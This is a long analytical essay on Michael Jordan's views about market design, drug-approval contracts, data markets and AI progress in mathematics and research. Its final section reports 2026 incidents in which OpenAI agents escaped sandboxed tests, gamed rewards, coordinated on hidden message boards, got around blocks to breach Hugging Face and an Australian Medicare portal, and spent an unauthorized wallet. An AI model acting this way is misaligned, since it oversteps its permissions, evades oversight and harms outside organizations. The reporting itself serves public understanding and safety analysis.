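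A pass-or-fail test can supply the e-value. If an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time, a score of 20 for a pass and 0 for a fail averages 1. A company that spends $10 million and passes may earn up to $200 million. If it wants to earn up to $1 billion, it needs a score of 100, so it must choose a test that an ineffective drug passes 1% of the time. The regulator can offer every valid e-value and let the company choose. Bates and colleagues proved that, in the simplest case, a company with an effective drug does best with a pass-or-fail test whose threshold is the trial's cost divided by its largest possible profit. Because the company's own interest leads it to the right threshold, the regulator doesn't need to know the size of the market.

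The table compares the two systems for the $10 million trial, assuming that its results follow a bell curve.

| Rule | Approval is worth | Ineffective drugs that pass | Average profit on an ineffective drug | Effective drugs that pass | Average profit on an effective drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed 5% threshold | $100 million | 5% | −$5 million | 80% | $70 million |
| Fixed 5% threshold | $1 billion | 5% | $40 million | 80% | $790 million |
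| E-value menu | $100 million | 10% | $0 | 89% | $79 million |
| E-value menu | $1 billion | 1% | $0 | 56% | $554 million |

For the less lucrative drug, the menu is more lenient than the fixed threshold, so more of the effective drugs are approved. For the $1 billion drug, it is stricter, so a trial of the same size misses more of the effective drugs. But a company with that much at stake can afford a larger trial, and e-values typically grow exponentially with the number of patients if the drug works.

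The regulator has to know what the trial cost, since a company that overstated its spending would get a larger license. It also has to enforce the limit on profit. Otherwise, a company could claim that a drug would earn little, choose the lenient test, and then earn a billion dollars from it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not limit drug prices or profits, so it would need new powers to run the full scheme.

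### What existing approval rules deter

Bates and colleagues also asked whether the FDA's existing standards already deter companies from seeking approval for placebos. They simplified the standards into three rules and set the total cost of trials at $50 million, a low figure, because a company testing a placebo would run small, cheap trials. The last three columns show the company's average profit or loss on a placebo, depending on what approval is worth.

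| Simplified rule | Chance that a placebo passes | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| Success in one trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Success in at least one of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The usual requirement of two successful trials deters companies from seeking approval for placebos, except for the most lucrative drugs. The loosest rule barely deters them even for a $1 billion drug. That rule is looser than normal FDA practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without.

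Some researchers want looser standards in general. In a 2019 analysis, Andrew Lo and two co-authors weighed the harm of bad drugs against the harm of withholding good ones and called for thresholds between 1% and 30%, depending on the disease. Bates and colleagues object that this analysis ignores how a looser standard would change which drugs companies submit.

Their calculation leaves out much of what restrains companies in practice. FDA reviewers use their judgment, insurers resist paying for doubtful drugs, and a company caught selling a placebo would face lawsuits and a ruined reputation. The table shows how strong the temptation is under each rule, not how many bad drugs are on the market.

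### Companies that don't know

A bigger gap in the model is that few companies know whether their drug works. In the example of the $100 million drug, the 5% threshold deters any company that knows its drug is useless. But a company that gives its drug a 10% chance of working can expect to earn $12.5 million from a trial that costs $10 million, so it applies. Applying remains worthwhile down to a chance of about 7%. If every applicant were at that limit, 47% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

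Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, turned this reasoning into a general upper limit on the share of approvals that are mistakes. A company that pays for a trial reveals that it sees at least some minimum chance of success. If a trial costs $200 million and a successful drug is worth $25 billion, at most 7% of approvals under the two-trial rule would be mistakes. The limit is 39% under the one-trial rule and 89% under the loosest rule. The limit falls if companies dislike risk, and for very cautious companies it is 23% under the one-trial rule. These are worst cases rather than estimates, and Shi and colleagues warn that real companies have more complicated motives than their formula assumes.

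Strict rules can also keep good drugs away from patients. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) let companies choose the size of their trials and had the regulator care about effective drugs that never reach patients. In their model, at a critical threshold, only companies with drugs at least as good as existing treatments gain by applying. A stricter threshold prevents no further mistakes and deters companies whose effective drugs have low sales. Using rough public figures on costs and revenue, they found that the familiar 5% threshold suits a drug with about the median revenue in its category. For a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion over its lifetime, the critical threshold is between 10% and 20%.

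This fits the warning from Bates and colleagues, since both papers imply that a single threshold is too lenient for blockbusters and too harsh for cheap drugs. But Hossain and colleagues assume that the regulator knows each drug's costs and revenue. If the regulator had to ask companies for these figures, every company would have a reason to predict poor sales. The e-value menu avoids this problem by limiting profits.

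Real trials also produce evidence gradually. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contracts to companies that can stop whenever they like. A regulator could, for example, let a company earn $50 million when its running e-value first reaches 10 and another $100 million when it reaches 20. An ineffective drug has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10 and a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Its expected earnings are therefore at most $5 million plus $5 million, which only covers the $10 million cost, no matter when the company stops.

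### A market for personal data

In *On Three-Layer Data Markets*, Fallah, Jordan and colleagues (2024) study the sale of user data. Platforms learn about a user while providing services and can sell what they learn to a buyer, such as an advertiser. One of their examples is Mastercard, which sells information about cardholders' purchases. A platform can protect the user by adding random noise to the data, but the buyer will then pay less.

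The platforms move first, deciding whether to offer a service and how much noise to add. The user then chooses which platforms to join, the platforms set their prices, and the buyer decides whose data to buy. Fallah and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice, and find it by working backward from the last move. The buyer will pay no more for a platform's data than the value it adds to the other platforms' data, so each platform charges that amount. The user joins platforms as long as the services are worth the loss of privacy. Platforms know this, so they add just enough noise to keep the user.

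To illustrate their formulas, suppose that each service is worth $6 to the user. Learning everything about the user would be worth $12 to the buyer and cost the user $24 in lost privacy. A single platform adds enough noise that the buyer learns a quarter of what it wants to know. The user loses $6 of privacy, which cancels out the value of the service, and the buyer pays $3 for information worth $3.

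With two platforms, the buyer learns half of what there is to know about the user. The user now gets $12 of services and loses $12 of privacy, so is no better off. Because the two platforms' data overlap, either set alone would reveal a third, worth $4 to the buyer, and the second set adds only $2. Neither platform can charge more than that, so the buyer pays $4 in total for information worth $6.

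Competition has helped the buyer but not the user. Fallah and colleagues proved that this also holds with more platforms, if the user cares enough about privacy. Adding platforms also raises the market's total gain, but the user gets none of the increase.

Jordan sounds more hopeful when he discusses this market informally. In May 2026, he described users moving to the platform with better privacy, which then gets more data and improves its service. He said that in an effective economic system, platforms would offer such protection without waiting for a regulator. In the paper, platforms do add noise to avoid losing users, but users gain nothing without regulation.

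### When noise beats a ban

The obvious regulation is to ban platforms from selling data. Fallah and colleagues found that a ban is best for the user if every platform can cover its costs from the service alone. It can backfire if some platforms, typically small ones, need the income from data. Suppose each platform also earns $6 from serving the user, and one costs $5 per user to run and the other $7. Under a ban, the second platform would lose $1 per user.

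| Rule | Platforms that stay | Services to the user | Privacy loss | User's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Both | $12 | $12 | $0 |
| Ban on selling data | Only the cheaper one | $6 | $0 | $6 |
| Minimum noise for both | Both | $12 | $4.80 | $7.20 |
| Ban for the cheaper one, minimum noise for the other | Both | $12 | $2.67 | $9.33 |

The noise requirement works here because the platform with higher costs can still sell blurred data for slightly more than the $1 it needs. If the buyer valued the data so little that this platform couldn't stay in business anyway, a ban would again be best. Some evidence suggests that privacy rules can drive out services. Fallah and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found the number of new apps fell by half after the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect.

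In this example, the user loses twice what the buyer gains from every sale of data. The only good reason to allow sales is that they keep the second platform in business, and a $1 fee could do the same. With a ban on sales and a $1 fee, the user would gain $11, more than under any rule in the table. The model has no such fees. Jordan has said that people expect online services to be free, which may be why platforms sell data instead of charging fees, but a better-designed market might change this habit.

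The paper also considers only one typical user. One person's data can reveal things about friends or relatives who never agreed to share anything, a problem the paper leaves for later work.

### Paying musicians and encyclopedia writers

United Masters, a music company on whose board Jordan sits, is an example of how he would like such markets to work. Like the data market, it connects three groups: musicians, listeners and brands. Machine learning recommends songs to listeners and matches songs to brands that need music. Musicians get paid as soon as a brand uses their song. The brand's money thus reaches the musician, unlike in the data market, where the third party's money goes to the platform. Other brands can see how the audience reacts and approach the musician themselves.

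Jordan reports that the company has signed over 1.5 million musicians and that the NBA, Bose and State Farm have used their music. The number of sign-ups is weak evidence of how many musicians earn a living this way. The design also favors music that suits advertisers. A songwriter with a small, devoted audience and no appeal to brands would still depend on listeners' money.

Jordan complains that an ordinary streaming platform stands between artist and listener and has little reason to share its income. He thinks Google made the same mistake with YouTube, when it could have let viewers pay creators directly. In 2025 he wrote that streaming companies even have a strong incentive to replace musicians with generative AI.

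Jordan sees a similar problem with text. He told Schrepel in November 2026 that AI summaries have weakened the incentive to write Wikipedia, and he wants a market in which value flows back to the contributors. Wikipedia's writers are volunteers, so they lose readers and recognition rather than income. Someone who gets the answer from a chatbot never sees the article, so they never correct it or become an editor. AI companies should worry about this too, because their models are trained on Wikipedia and would have the same gaps.

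Paying contributors is difficult. The data-market paper shows that when sources overlap, the price of each falls to the value it adds to the rest. One article among millions adds almost nothing to a language model, even if the model needs the whole collection. Contributors who sold their work individually would therefore earn very little, so they would probably have to bargain as a group. Payment could also harm a volunteer project by attracting people who write whatever pays.

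Jordan welcomed Anthropic's decision to pay people for data, saying that this "has got to be the future". But a payment for work that already exists mainly compensates its author. For payments to encourage new work, writers would have to know in advance that a good article will earn them something.

### How far the assumptions hold

Jordan admits that the data market is a toy model and that he doesn't yet have many great examples of economic thinking applied to such systems. Bates and colleagues checked their contracts against simplified FDA rules, not real applications. Few of the designs Jordan favors have had a large public trial, apart from simple schemes such as road charges.

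Both models also assume that people and companies calculate their own advantage correctly. Jordan agrees that economists assume too much rationality, and says that data on how people really behave can replace some of those assumptions. Such data would help, but they describe behavior under the old rules, which a new market changes. He adds that a good market, as in the example of drivers in a hurry, doesn't need a designer who knows everyone's preferences.

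The drug contracts meet this standard better than the data market does. Chugg and colleagues point out that the limit on an ineffective drug's expected reward holds whatever the company's preferences are. Bates and colleagues proved that a company that dislikes risk will also decline the contract if its drug is ineffective. Their proof doesn't cover companies that like risk. A start-up with one drug and its investors' money might take a bet that loses on average, because it would get rich if the drug passed and would go bankrupt anyway without the bet.

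Markets can also fail through monopoly. Jordan says Spotify may be close to one and doubts that competition sets the prices it pays artists. He hopes underpaid artists will move to rival services but leaves it to economists to decide whether regulation is needed. This is a weak answer from someone who wants engineers to build markets. A successful platform tends to attract everyone, so United Masters could one day have the same power over its musicians.

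### AI companies that supply their own evidence

Jordan applies the drug example to AI. He imagines an agency that decides which self-driving vehicles may go on sale, and on what terms. The AI companies that supply the vehicles know more about them than the agency does, and they weigh the chance of passing its tests against the cost. Jordan suggests that the agency use contracts based on e-values.

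Regulators are in a similar position when developers of general-purpose models supply their own safety evidence. So are outside reviewers such as METR, which assessed a risk report that Anthropic wrote about its own models. The developer chooses which tests to run and knows which results it left out. Some researchers have begun to apply the statistics to AI services. Chugg and colleagues mention work by Velasevic and colleagues on contracts that protect customers from a provider that secretly switches them to a worse model.

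That use is promising because customers can test the service repeatedly. The safety of a new model is harder to put into a contract, since the regulator needs a test that an unsafe model would rarely pass, and no such test exists for failures that nobody has thought of. The contracts are also poorly suited to very dangerous products, because they make an unsafe product unprofitable on average but do not limit the harm it does if it passes by luck.

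## General-purpose models that do research

Jordan's drug contracts and data markets need people to design them. The leading AI companies expect machines to do more and more of that kind of work, which comes close to building an artificial chemist and leaving it to plan the factory. Google DeepMind's founders long summed up their mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. In May 2019, two months before the journal version of Jordan's essay appeared, Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money. Once it had built a generally intelligent system, he said, it would ask the system how to earn a return for investors. (OpenAI ended up selling subscriptions, an idea that people had without its help.)

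The companies now apply the same plan to AI itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as "increasingly being used to build the next version of themselves".

In May 2026, Jordan's interviewer at Machine Learning Street Talk put a version of this view to him, that more capable systems would take care of all his economics without separate work. Jordan replied that chemical engineers who just threw things together in the 1940s would have got "a lot of explosions" and unprofitable plants. This is a fair reply to a company that scales up its models and assumes the results will be good, but it works less well against a company whose models can predict which designs will fail.

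### From small improvements to the Riemann hypothesis

As recently as 2025, AI's results in mathematics were modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried a system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have got any one of these results in a few months.

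In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and believed this number could grow only very slightly faster than *n*. The model proved that some arrangements have more pairs than he thought possible. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

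In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, disproved the Jacobian conjecture with a counterexample he found using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. If a rule's Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, you can run the rule backward near any point. The conjecture was that a single rule of the same kind would then reverse it everywhere. To check the counterexample, you calculate the determinant and confirm that the rule sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that this check is very quick but that brute force would almost certainly not have found the example.

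Two of the most famous problems in mathematics followed. In September, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, the standard description of how fluids move, can break down. This was the second of the seven Millennium Prize problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, dates from 1859 and limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula misses the exact count by at most 1.1 million. In August, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the proven share of the relevant points, called zeros, that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*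 (2026) describes. On November 20, Alpöge released a full proof that he had found with Claude.

That proof fills more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026), so nobody could have refereed it in the usual way. Alpöge published it in Lean, a formal language in which a small program can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Volunteers confirmed that the theorem matched a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and several independently written checkers accepted all 17 million lines.

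One of those checkers was only months old. Its creator recalls in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. He had never seen an agent do so without being asked, but he built a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

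Earlier in November, a system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The system found the proof on the third day of its run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) in The Quantum Insider. The theorem shows that, for yes-or-no questions, quantum computers can't get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data than classical computers on most random inputs. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who posed the conjecture, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and human experts have read and understood it.

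In 2019, Jordan wrote that "high-level reasoning and thought remain elusive" and that human-imitative AI was very far from its goals. The first claim was fair at the time, but the second has turned out to be wrong about reasoning, at least in mathematics, and much sooner than most people expected. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that a week before the proof was announced, forecasters on Metaculus still expected the hypothesis to be solved around 2035. Jordan could reply that a machine that finds proofs doesn't think as a person does, but a company that wants an artificial chemist needs it to reason well, whether or not it thinks like a person.

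### What is left for mathematicians

In May 2026, Jordan predicted that AI would make mathematicians go faster "but it won't put them out of business". Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof, quoted by Mowshowitz, fits the first half of that prediction. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and he steered the search toward the right version of the full problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The timeline in his letter runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16, less than six weeks later.

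People also supplied the starting point for some of the work on fluids. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster posted related results hours before OpenAI's announcement. He and Alpöge had found them by building on a program of the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

In other projects, people contributed much less. In August, a team of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days. Anthropic says that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the project shows that the agents can work accurately for days more than it shows originality.

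Explaining the results may be the job mathematicians keep longest. In August, Alpöge announced another result, about whether a six-dimensional sphere has a certain geometric structure, and attached a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written." Mathematicians could spend years making the Riemann proof understandable to people, though a future model may well write a better explanation first.

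Young mathematicians are pessimistic about staying in academia. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% thought that, over the previous couple of months, they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Almost all answered before OpenAI published hundreds of AI-generated results on October 6, and so before the Riemann proof too. The survey measured expectations, and worried people may have been more likely to respond. Universities also pay mathematicians to teach, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't change that.

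Jordan blames talk of superintelligence for demoralizing people in their twenties. These mathematicians probably had a more concrete reason to be demoralized, since AI had begun to do the work they were training for. Their prospects would not recover if technology leaders changed how they talk on podcasts.

### A diagnostician and a junior chemist

Medicine is closer to the systems Jordan cares about. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in Science. In the version the company described in 2025, a language model simulates a panel of five doctors, including one who keeps a list of possible diseases and one who argues against the leading diagnosis. In the new study, the system and generalist physicians each had to ask questions and order tests to diagnose simulated cases.

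According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system got 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine right, while physicians with reference materials got 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system got 80% right and the physicians got 47%.

These differences are large, and the emergency cases suggest that they aren't limited to medical puzzles. The comparison still somewhat favors the machine, because a generalist who met one of the journal's cases in real life would call a specialist. In a simulation, every answer about the patient also comes from one consistent record, while in a hospital the system might have to work from three medicine lists that disagree. And because all the journal's patients had something seriously wrong, their cases can't show how often the system would send a healthy person for needless tests, which was the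 harm in Jordan's story about the prenatal scan.

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, which is close to a literal artificial chemist. The system connects GPT-4, a general-purpose model that is now several generations old, to web search, equipment manuals and a laboratory robot. The researchers asked it to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms. It looked up the reactions, chose ingredients from those on hand, worked out the quantities and wrote the robot's instructions, and people only had to move the sample plates. When the code for a heating device failed, Coscientist consulted the manual and fixed the mistake. Chemical analysis found the intended product of both reactions.

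The first half of Jordan's question had a modest answer by 2023. The second half, about the factory, is a different kind of problem. A reaction vessel ten times wider, with the same shape, holds a thousand times as much but has only a hundred times the surface, so each liter has a tenth of the surface through which to lose heat. A reaction that is safe in a flask can run away in a tank. Chemical engineers know this, and a good model could surely explain it, but the Coscientist experiment didn't test whether the model could design a safe and profitable plant.

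### AI research, the companies' own factory

The companies have gone furthest with the plan in their own laboratories. Early in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. Those figures predate the most capable current models, and better estimates are hard to get. In May, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, objected that Anthropic's survey of its own staff was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR then got extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret the evidence they had.

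Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half deciding what to try and waiting for experiments. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the research would go only twice as fast. To gain more, AI would also have to choose the experiments or make them run faster.

Such gains may matter a great deal, because algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' abilities in recent years, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, less than outsiders had usually assumed, though Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If better methods produce most of the progress, an AI system that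 finds them speeds up the main source of progress, and people may reasonably ask whether they could keep control of the process.

The gains called "algorithmic" may come mostly from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. Their largest runs used about a ten-millionth of 10^26 calculations, so the balance could be different at full scale. But their result fits Jordan's view that a model's abilities come largely from the many people who wrote its training text, and it strengthens his case for paying them.

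### Answers a computer can check

Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk that models do worst on new scientific questions, but he had in mind questions that depend on measurements, like the one on proteins and phosphorylation. His warning doesn't cover the Riemann proof, even though it is at the far edge of knowledge, because a proof needs no measurements and Lean catches every mistake in it.

A model that is usually wrong can still produce a correct result if a checker reliably rejects its mistakes. Suppose a model's attempts at a proof are right only once in 1,000 tries. If it makes 5,000 attempts and a perfect checker rejects the failures, it has a 99.3% chance of producing a correct proof. If the checker instead wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs, it will pass about 50 of them along with five good ones, so only one in eleven accepted proofs will be correct. This method also requires attempts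 that can be tested quickly. Nobody could make 5,000 attempts if each one required reorganizing a hospital ward and waiting a year to see whether fewer patients died.

Checking also matters during reinforcement learning, since developers can reward successful outputs only if they can score them. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's essay, reports that three older OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general index of ability. Most of that improvement must have come from training after the text-prediction stage. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning.

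Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could end humanity, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. If he is right, the limits of those methods also support Jordan's argument, because much of what makes a hospital or a market work is slow and expensive to test.

The best evidence on work that can't be checked automatically comes from Epoch AI, a research group that gave six recent models tasks from its own projects and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model reached the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to recycle existing ideas and stick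 with their first attempt. They also had trouble identifying which findings mattered, and they rated their own work higher than better work done by people.

A model that judges its own mediocre analysis to be good is a poor candidate to redesign a health system unsupervised. But 82% is a high score for such open-ended work, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Epoch is also a single small employer whose tasks are mostly research, so its results are weak evidence about nursing or freight.

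### Looking for the gains outside the laboratory

If general-purpose models were already fixing the systems that Jordan worries about, some of the benefit should appear in company accounts and national statistics, but little has so far. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the effects of the stock market boom. That is money spent on AI rather than a benefit from using it. Furman described the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large".

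Neither source is conclusive. McKinsey counts companies that see any effect, so its figure would stay the same even if the firms already using AI gained ten times as much from it. Competition can also force companies to pass their savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds almost nothing to GDP, even though mathematicians value it. The models that produced the most impressive results of 2026 are months old or still unreleased, so most businesses have had no time to reorganize around them.

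Electric power had a similar delay. American power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David found that factories got their large productivity gains only in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and left everything else as it was. The gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work. This history supports Jordan, since redesigning the factory was a separate job that took decades. It also supports the AI companies, because the redesign depended on having a good motor.

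The evidence from Jordan's own domains is also inconclusive. The safety record of driverless cars comes from specialized systems, and MAI-DxO has been tested only on simulated patients. Neither shows whether a general-purpose model can make a hospital, a market or a road network work better as a whole.

Researchers could test the artificial chemist question more directly than Jordan did with his analogy. They could give one group of hospitals the best general-purpose models, give a similar group the same money for better records, local testing and staff, and compare how patients fared. A third group could use the models to decide how to improve its records, which might be the most useful thing an artificial chemist can do.

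## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, research agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of other organizations, though nobody had told them to. Jordan blames bad engineering, while many safety researchers see an early case of the loss of control they have long warned about.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, announced that autonomous AI agents had broken into part of the company's production systems. The company didn't know whose agents they were and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

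The agents had been taking a hacking test that OpenAI runs to learn how well its models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test ran with reduced safeguards, on isolated computers that were supposed to have no internet access. Starting on July 8, agents escaped this isolation and left messages for one another on an internal software service. Between July 11 and 13, according to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

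METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behavior without payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model accounted for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

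OpenAI had several warnings. Agents began leaving each other messages on May 12. Later that month, an internal team noticed some of these messages, along with forbidden internet use. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a run of the same hacking test and advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the internal service they were using. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on July 7, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

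### A Medicare portal and the wider count

The breach in Australia began when OpenAI staff asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The agent was repeatedly blocked but found a way around the blocks into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. Investigators have found no evidence that it saw anyone's personal information. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data was "not sitting behind a particularly high fence", but was concerned that the agent had got past it without being asked to.

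OpenAI reported the breach by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw the message a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
| --- | --- | --- |
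| Breach | July 11 to 13 | June 19 |
| OpenAI identified it | July 20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI told the organization | July 20 | September 10 |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | July 21 | September 24 |

OpenAI quickly told Hugging Face once it understood what had happened, but Hugging Face had already discovered the attack. Australia hadn't discovered its breach, so it depended on OpenAI to report it, and OpenAI took at least 29 days.

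By October 16, OpenAI had published a page describing 19 cases from January to October 6. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sent notices to over 100 affected organizations by September 26, though some of the notices concerned minor activity.

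### OpenAI's explanation

According to OpenAI, the patterns behind the Hugging Face attack were that agents cheated for reward, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and took on goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already found the answers by cheating but kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. The program didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

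Training may have taught the agents to behave this way. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. It also found that the training then reinforced this behavior. OpenAI hadn't given the agents the instructions and controls it uses in its public products, either. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's standard setup made the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

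The safeguards are a large improvement, but they may not be enough for a company that runs agents on this scale. Suppose one run in 100 goes wrong without the safeguards and one in 10,000 with them. The company would still have 100 incidents in a million runs.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack, so they have an advantage on this case that they won't have on the next one. An alert also doesn't help if staff let the run continue, as they did in June. METR and Redwood can't settle these points, because their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover the effectiveness of safeguards or the planned remedies.

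Impossible hacking tasks also can't explain the Medicare breach, because the agent's task there was to look up spending figures. That agent was similarly persistent, though, and it also lacked the usual safeguards.

### Jordan's reading and the safety researchers'

Cerf asked Jordan whether the Hugging Face attack was only "fear marketing" or showed something new about the models. Jordan replied, "Both, but above all, these are bad engineering practices." He described OpenAI's tests as rather stupid experiments that let the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them to do it. He said people who expect AI to end in disaster were then delighted to present the agents as self-aware machines looking for a way to destroy humanity.

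The evidence supports much of this. OpenAI tried to isolate the agents, so saying that it let them do whatever they wanted is an exaggeration. But it gave them tasks that might have no solution, did not use safeguards it already had, rewarded similar behavior in training and kept going after an alert. Nothing in the published findings suggests that the agents wanted to harm people, and Greenblatt notes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

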